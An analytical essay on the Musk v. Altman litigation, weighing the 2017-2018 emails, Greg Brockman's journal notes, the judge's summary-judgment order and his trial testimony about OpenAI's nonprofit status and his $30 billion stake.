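Musk replied nine minutes after "Honest Thoughts" arrived. He wrote that they could "go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he said, he was a fool paying for their start-up. He then wrote that the earlier terms were off the table, and Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. OpenAI's copy dates all three replies to 2:17 p.m., but the archive dates Altman's to the following morning.

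On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure". She wrote that they knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't go off and do something else, and Musk answered "Ok".

This is the closest the September emails come to the promise Musk says he relied on, though it falls well short. Zilis relayed a preference and an acknowledgement that a guarantee would be needed, but nobody gave that guarantee in the exchange. In October, according to OpenAI's 2026 account, Zilis brought Musk's conditions: two more board seats for him, a promise not to quit for some time, and an agreement not to poach staff. Brockman and Sutskever considered these but never accepted them. When they asked her whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, she said he might agree, but not for six to nine months. If that's accurate, Musk hadn't ruled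 out a for-profit either.

Still, Musk had some reason to think the matter was closed. In a second message on 22 September, Zilis told him that, according to Altman, almost everyone at OpenAI had been told the for-profit was not happening. She added that Brockman and Sutskever believed they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations with a real effort, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. By her account, Altman had lost a lot of trust in both men, found their behaviour childish at times, and was taking ten days away to think.

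### Tesla, a coin offering and the capped-profit company

Musk's next idea was to move OpenAI into Tesla, with an immediate budget of a billion dollars that would then grow exponentially. Karpathy made the best case for it in January 2018. He argued that building a product from scratch would distract OpenAI from research and that outside investors might push it in the wrong direction, whereas Tesla could pay for AGI by selling self-driving cars.

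Brockman and Sutskever had already objected in "Honest Thoughts" that Tesla has a duty to maximise shareholder returns. In his notes of 6 November 2017, Brockman ranked the alternatives. He put a B-corp with an "appropriate control structure" first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to do their own thing last. He also preferred the nonprofit to Tesla.

In January 2018, OpenAI hoped to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary by selling digital tokens to the public in an initial coin offering. Zilis later described the plan as an "instrument to purchase compute in advance", so buyers would presumably have held a claim on future computing power. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed to the plan in mid-January and told them they had solved the long-term funding problem. On 21 January, Altman warned him that members of the safety team had "a lot of concerns". Ten days later, Musk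 refused to support the offering, predicting a "massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved. Brockman replied that this matched "the evolution of our own thinking".

In the same email he urged OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit. He had just spent some weeks on a plan with a for-profit subsidiary, and Musk knew it, so both must have taken "non-profit" to allow some kind of business underneath.

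The capped-profit company of 2019 seems to have been mainly Altman's design. Zilis reported that by 25 March 2018 Altman was considering an investment by four or five large corporations, with returns capped at 50 times their money. The first investors eventually got a cap of 100 times. Brockman's part, as far as the emails show, was to pitch to potential funders and turn down the alternatives.

On paper, the new company met Brockman's condition of August 2017, because the nonprofit's board governed it and no one person owned a majority. He now says that OpenAI's structure changed while its mission stayed "invariant", and that he can't see any other way OpenAI could have got to where it is. His account of the changing structure fits the record, since he was already listing structures as temporary stages in July 2017. But his claim that he can't see another way is hard to accept, because within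 about six months he had seriously considered a B-corp under Musk, a donor-funded nonprofit and a coin offering.

### A single controller, or Musk?

OpenAI says its founders refused to let any one person control AGI. Musk's side can answer that Brockman just wanted to be rid of Musk. Brockman's journal from September 2017 helps their argument. He wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", a line the judge quoted in her January 2026 order, according to Fortune (2026).

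The timing favours OpenAI. Brockman and Sutskever made their demand about control in August, when they still wanted Musk as a partner and were ready to let him run the company for two or three years. The demand would also have bound any successor. In the November ranking, the option Brockman liked best also came with a condition about control. These facts suggest that the principle was more than an excuse.

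But the principle was narrower than OpenAI makes it sound. Brockman didn't mind one person being in charge, but he objected to an arrangement that nobody could undo, though he nearly accepted one in September. He seems to have disliked dealing with Musk more as the talks went on, and by November he and his colleagues were privately considering removing Musk from the board. The refusal to join Tesla doesn't show whether he objected to shareholders or to Musk, because Tesla would have meant both.

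A better test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board used the kind of check on a leader that Brockman had asked for in 2017 and dismissed Altman as chief executive. Brockman sided with Altman and resigned in protest the same day. Both men were back within a week. Brockman told Stratechery that the crisis grew out of "interpersonal tensions that had built up". He may have had good reasons to think the board was wrong.

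## What the private journal shows about honesty and money

Brockman started his private journal in 2010, and he told the jury that it held jotted, disorganised thoughts that sometimes contradicted each other, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. He found seeing it in the case "very painful", though he said he wasn't ashamed of anything in it. The entries cited at trial run from 2015 to 2023, and Brockman had to read some of them aloud, as *OpenAI President Forced to Read Personal Diary in Court Amid Musk's Lawsuit* recounts.

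The public has seen only fragments of the journal. In mid-January 2026 it was still under seal except for lines that Judge Gonzalez Rogers had quoted, according to *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk’s best evidence* (2026), a post on the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. On 16 January OpenAI answered the extracts in Musk's filing with longer passages, all from 6 November 2017. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give portions of the journal to newspapers and authors who are suing it over copyright. The order gave more lawyers access, but nobody outside the litigation can check how typical the published entries are.

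### The notes of 6 November 2017

The talks about a for-profit under Musk had ended nearly seven weeks before this date. Musk had stopped his quarterly donations, wanted a commitment to the nonprofit, and was trying to bring his co-founders into Tesla. The co-founders had to decide what to tell him.

OpenAI's extract opens with a conversation among Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Altman wanted Musk to stay on the board and didn't want to "go to war". Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy in a nonprofit. Altman said he mainly wanted the other two to be motivated, and that if the nonprofit would make them unhappy, they should work out the B-corp. Brockman and Sutskever then had breakfast, and Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp." He added that they also wanted to get back to work and that the way there wasn't clear.

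Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He drafted a more guarded statement: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". A few lines later he admitted that he didn't feel great about any of it, and wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out".

Zilis had asked Brockman how they would raise billions in a nonprofit. He couldn't see them making it a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". If they did, he thought, Musk's story would "correctly" be that they had not been honest about "still wanting to do the for profit just without him".

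OpenAI cut the text at this point. When it resumes, Brockman describes the meeting with Musk, who had told them that raising money was very hard. Musk said he had tried to win over Bill Gates, who hadn't even stopped by the office, and that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion. But he told them to try, and offered to give new donors fancy titles and reduce his own. Brockman thought the meeting couldn't have gone better, and that if they succeeded, they would have outperformed Musk at something he was great at.

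Brockman only then wrote the line that became famous. He had realised that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]", meaning "to convert to a b-corp without him". He added that this would be "pretty morally bankrupt" and that "he's really not an idiot".

The ranked options, with the B-corp first and the nonprofit second, also come from this day's notes. OpenAI quoted them only in its commentary, so their place in the sequence is unknown. Brockman didn't say whether Musk would be part of the B-corp.

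### Musk's reading

Musk's case from the journal is strong. In September his co-founders let him believe they wanted to continue as a nonprofit. By November Brockman had concluded that he wanted a for-profit and wanted Musk gone. He knew that a promise to stay a nonprofit might be a lie, and he expected that Musk would rightly complain of dishonesty. He then met Musk, talked about raising donations, and came away delighted. That same day he called converting to a for-profit without Musk morally bankrupt. Days later, under the heading "our plan", he wrote that they had been thinking "maybe we should flip to a for profit". In January he told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit. Fourteen months later OpenAI had a for-profit without Musk, and Brockman owned part of it.

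On this view, Brockman can't claim he misunderstood his obligations, because he had written them down. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026), Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the evidence showed "knowingly false assurances".

### OpenAI's reading

OpenAI reads the same notes as a record of Brockman and Sutskever declining to deceive Musk, and wrote that "no one ever lied to Elon." Musk had asked them to commit to the nonprofit on the terms that Zilis brought in October. They thought it would be deceptive to accept those terms and later create a for-profit without his approval, so they didn't accept. They considered removing him from the board but decided against it. OpenAI also quoted a line from the notes in which Brockman recorded Sutskever's feeling that "we morally should not be kicking elon out" and should try to make the nonprofit work.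 Musk then left of his own accord.

Brockman supported this account when he testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, according to Yuan (2026), in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*. He also said that he and Sutskever had left Musk on the board because removing him felt wrong personally, even though it felt right for the mission.

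### The commitment he wouldn't give

In the line about a lie, Brockman was deciding not to make a statement because it might turn out false, and he immediately drafted a more careful one. Musk's filing introduced the line with the claim that Brockman had "privately fretted about concealing their plans", which is a poor description of it.

The problem with OpenAI's version is that the printed notes don't mention board seats, poaching or a promise not to quit. The only condition in them is about doing a B-corp three months later. OpenAI may well be right about the background, since Musk had demanded "a firm commitment" in September. But reading the notes that way makes Brockman's worry narrower than the one he wrote down. He didn't want to claim to be committed to the nonprofit at all, whether or not Musk got two more seats.

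OpenAI has the stronger argument about this line, because Brockman appears to have kept to his decision. None of the released documents shows him telling Musk that he was committed.

### Confession or prediction

The line about honesty is worded as a prediction. Brockman was imagining a future conversion, the fight it would cause, and what Musk would say about it. Musk would not have that story to tell if OpenAI never converted.

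The word "correctly" is harder to explain away, because it was Brockman's own judgment of the story. He also already had the wish he was describing. He and Sutskever had decided over breakfast that they wanted the B-corp, and he had just written that they wanted Musk out. He could still have made the prediction false by telling Musk what they wanted.

In FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge quotes a sentence from the same notes about what he told Musk instead, which was that they "wanted to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there". OpenAI's extract omits this sentence, which would fit in the gap just before Musk's reply, beginning "he was like, ok".

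The statement was true but incomplete. They did spend the following weeks raising money, and by mentioning the $10 billion they hinted fairly strongly that donations might not be enough. But the statement was less candid than the draft, which at least mentioned "concerns", and on the published evidence they didn't tell Musk that they would rather have a for-profit without him. OpenAI says their preference for a B-corp was no secret. There is some support for this, because they had asked Zilis in October whether a B-corp with Musk was still possible, but Brockman didn't feel guilty about a B-corp that included Musk.

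So OpenAI may be right that nobody lied, even though Brockman's prediction was accurate. He had held himself to a higher standard than avoiding false statements, and he seems to have known he was falling short.

### Whether the September assurance was false

The November notes are weak evidence of what Brockman intended on 22 September, more than six weeks earlier. In between, Musk had set his conditions and begun pressing for Tesla, either of which could have changed Brockman's mind. Only the word "still", in "still wanting to do the for profit", helps Musk, because it suggests that the wish had never gone away.

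Gonzalez Rogers described Brockman as having assured Musk through an email to Zilis, but the exhibit list in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) has Zilis writing to Musk, so the wording of the assurance was hers. A person can also prefer one structure and honestly agree to continue with another, as Sutskever's remark about being happy in a nonprofit illustrates.

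The notes are more damaging to the email of January 2018, which Brockman wrote afterwards and in his own words, hedged though it was.

### "Steal the non-profit from him"

Brockman said in court that this line was about forcing Musk off the board. Lopatto was willing to believe him, and the wording allows that reading if pushing Musk out was the way to take the nonprofit in order to convert it. But Brockman did write about conversion, so the line can't be only about a board seat.

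Musk's complaint is much weaker than it would be if his partners had removed him first, because he resigned, received the plans for the new company and turned down a share in it. Altman sent him the terms on 31 August 2018, and Musk's money manager, Jared Birchall, read them and called the structure "pretty plain vanilla". In a 2022 text to Musk, Altman recalled that OpenAI had offered Musk equity when it set up the company and that Musk hadn't wanted it.

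Musk still gave just under $10 million towards the office rent after leaving the board. The nonprofit moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company, and the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer.

Brockman described a wrong to Musk, as if the nonprofit were partly his, but a charity doesn't belong to its donors. Musk's resignation could release his co-founders from what they owed him as a partner, but not from what they owed the charity's purpose. Musk's lawyers got their best phrase from Brockman's note, but because the note is about treating Musk badly, it isn't much evidence that the co-founders betrayed that purpose, which is the claim the lawyers took to trial.

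### What each side cut

Musk's lawyers quoted the notes in short pieces. OpenAI printed the words on either side:

| Quoted in Musk's filing | Left out |
|---|---|
| "we truly want the b-corp" | It was "not super clear how we get there" |
| "then it was a lie" | The draft statement about "concerns" and fundraising |
| "still wanting to do the for profit" | "just without him" |
| "pretty morally bankrupt" | "and he's really not an idiot" |

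The third omission is the most curious because "just without him" makes Brockman look worse. But the phrase also implies that a for-profit with Musk had been under discussion, which was inconvenient for Musk, who objected to a for-profit in his lawsuit. The last omitted passage hurts Brockman slightly because it suggests he was thinking about getting caught as well as about right and wrong.

OpenAI's post is also incomplete. Besides the cut in the middle of the notes, it leaves out the "our plan" entry from a few days later and everything Brockman wrote about becoming rich.

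### How the judge used the journal

To rule on OpenAI's motion for summary judgment, Gonzalez Rogers had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk and decide only whether a jury could reasonably find for him. She concluded that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", but not that he had intended to. In a footnote to her account of the facts, she wrote that the parties might disagree about their significance but not their existence.

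The notes mattered to the fraud claim because, under California law, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. OpenAI argued that the assurances of late 2017 and early 2018 weren't statements of fact, and that Musk had already given most of his money by then. The judge answered that whether OpenAI would stay a nonprofit was potentially a matter of fact, and that the timing affected damages and the deadline for suing. The definition of fraud in her order also covers concealment and nondisclosure, so Brockman might still have been liable even though he never said "committed".

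In her fraud analysis, the judge wrote that Brockman couldn't say he was committed because that "would be 'a lie'". She left out his condition, which was that it would be a lie if they were doing a B-corp three months later, although she had quoted it in full earlier in the order. She was entitled to draw the harsher inference for the purpose of the motion. But someone who reads only that passage will think Brockman admitted to something he hadn't.

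She didn't rely on the journal in her reasoning on the charitable trust claim, which depended on whether Musk had the right to sue and whether he had attached conditions to his gifts. When Musk dropped the fraud claims, the case no longer included the legal question to which she had found the notes most relevant.

### The first billion

Brockman wrote more plainly about money. In a 2017 entry about getting away from Musk, he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He wrote that accepting Musk's terms "nukes two things": their ability to choose, "though maybe we could overrule him", and "the economics".

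Accounts differ on when Brockman wrote the entry, and the date matters. The judge's order puts it in September, and Local News Matters in August. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, says Brockman wrote it just days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would be the most damaging timing for Brockman. The contents suggest an earlier day, because overruling Musk and dividing the shares were subjects of the negotiation that ended on 20 September, two days before that assurance. Brockman also tied the entry to the negotiation in court, where he said he had been deciding whether to accept Musk's terms or let him leave and start a separate company.

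Under a share table from that negotiation, Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would each have had 11.01%, and Musk 51.20%. For Brockman's stake to reach his figure, the company would have had to be worth about $9.1 billion, ignoring later dilution.

At his deposition, Brockman called money a "secondary consideration" after the mission, then conceded that it "definitely mattered", according to *Highlights Musk v Altman OpenAI* (2026). That ranking is open to doubt because he and Sutskever had admitted in "Honest Thoughts" that they let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions. In November, under "our plan", he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He told the jury that another line, "making the money for us sounds great and all", was about unsuccessful fundraising. That explanation is hard to believe, as Lopatto also found.

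The best evidence in Brockman's favor is his ranked list, in which he put a well-funded nonprofit, where he would own nothing, above quitting to start a new company, where he could have owned a lot. Someone who cared mostly about reaching $1 billion would probably have reversed them. His first choice was still the B-corp, so the list is a reason to think that money mattered to him but was secondary.

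### The other $29 billion

Questioned by Musk's lawyer Steven Molo on 4 May 2026, Brockman confirmed that he put no money into OpenAI's for-profit in return for his $30 billion stake. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, the stake is about 3.5% of the company, much less than the 2017 table would have given him. He said he took no part in the board vote that awarded him the equity, according to *30 billion and counting OpenAI’s nonprofit mask slips in court*.

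Brockman said $1 billion would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo repeatedly asked why, in that case, he hadn't given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit, and at one point asked whether it took $30 billion to get him out of bed in the morning. "That is not what I'm saying," Brockman replied. The judge said he "hasn't really answered the question", the Miami Herald reported. Brockman eventually conceded that he hadn't given the money back.

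Comparing the $1 billion in Brockman's journal with the value of his shares in 2026 was dramatic, but the argument was weaker than it sounded. He had asked himself how to reach $1 billion, which isn't a promise to stop there, and the value of his shares in 2026 can't show what he intended in 2017. Brockman replied that the nonprofit's own stake, worth as much as $200 billion, had made it one of the best-resourced charities in the world. That is relevant to whether the charity lost out, but it doesn't explain why he needed to own so much.

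Molo did better with Brockman's other holdings, which included stakes in Cerebras, Stripe, CoreWeave and Helion. All four companies have deals with OpenAI. Brockman had discussed merging Cerebras, a chip company, with OpenAI in 2017. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion of Cerebras chips, and Brockman accepted that the deal might have made his shares more valuable. He also held 1% of Altman's family office, as *OpenAI’s president does “all the things,” except answer a question* notes. These interests make it harder to take his word that money has always come second, though they have nothing to do with his state of mind in 2017.

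The smallest and perhaps most awkward sum was the $100,000 that Brockman promised to OpenAI's charity but never donated. He testified that Altman had not instructed him to pay it, according to *OpenAI President Discloses His Stake In the Company Is Worth $30 Billion*.
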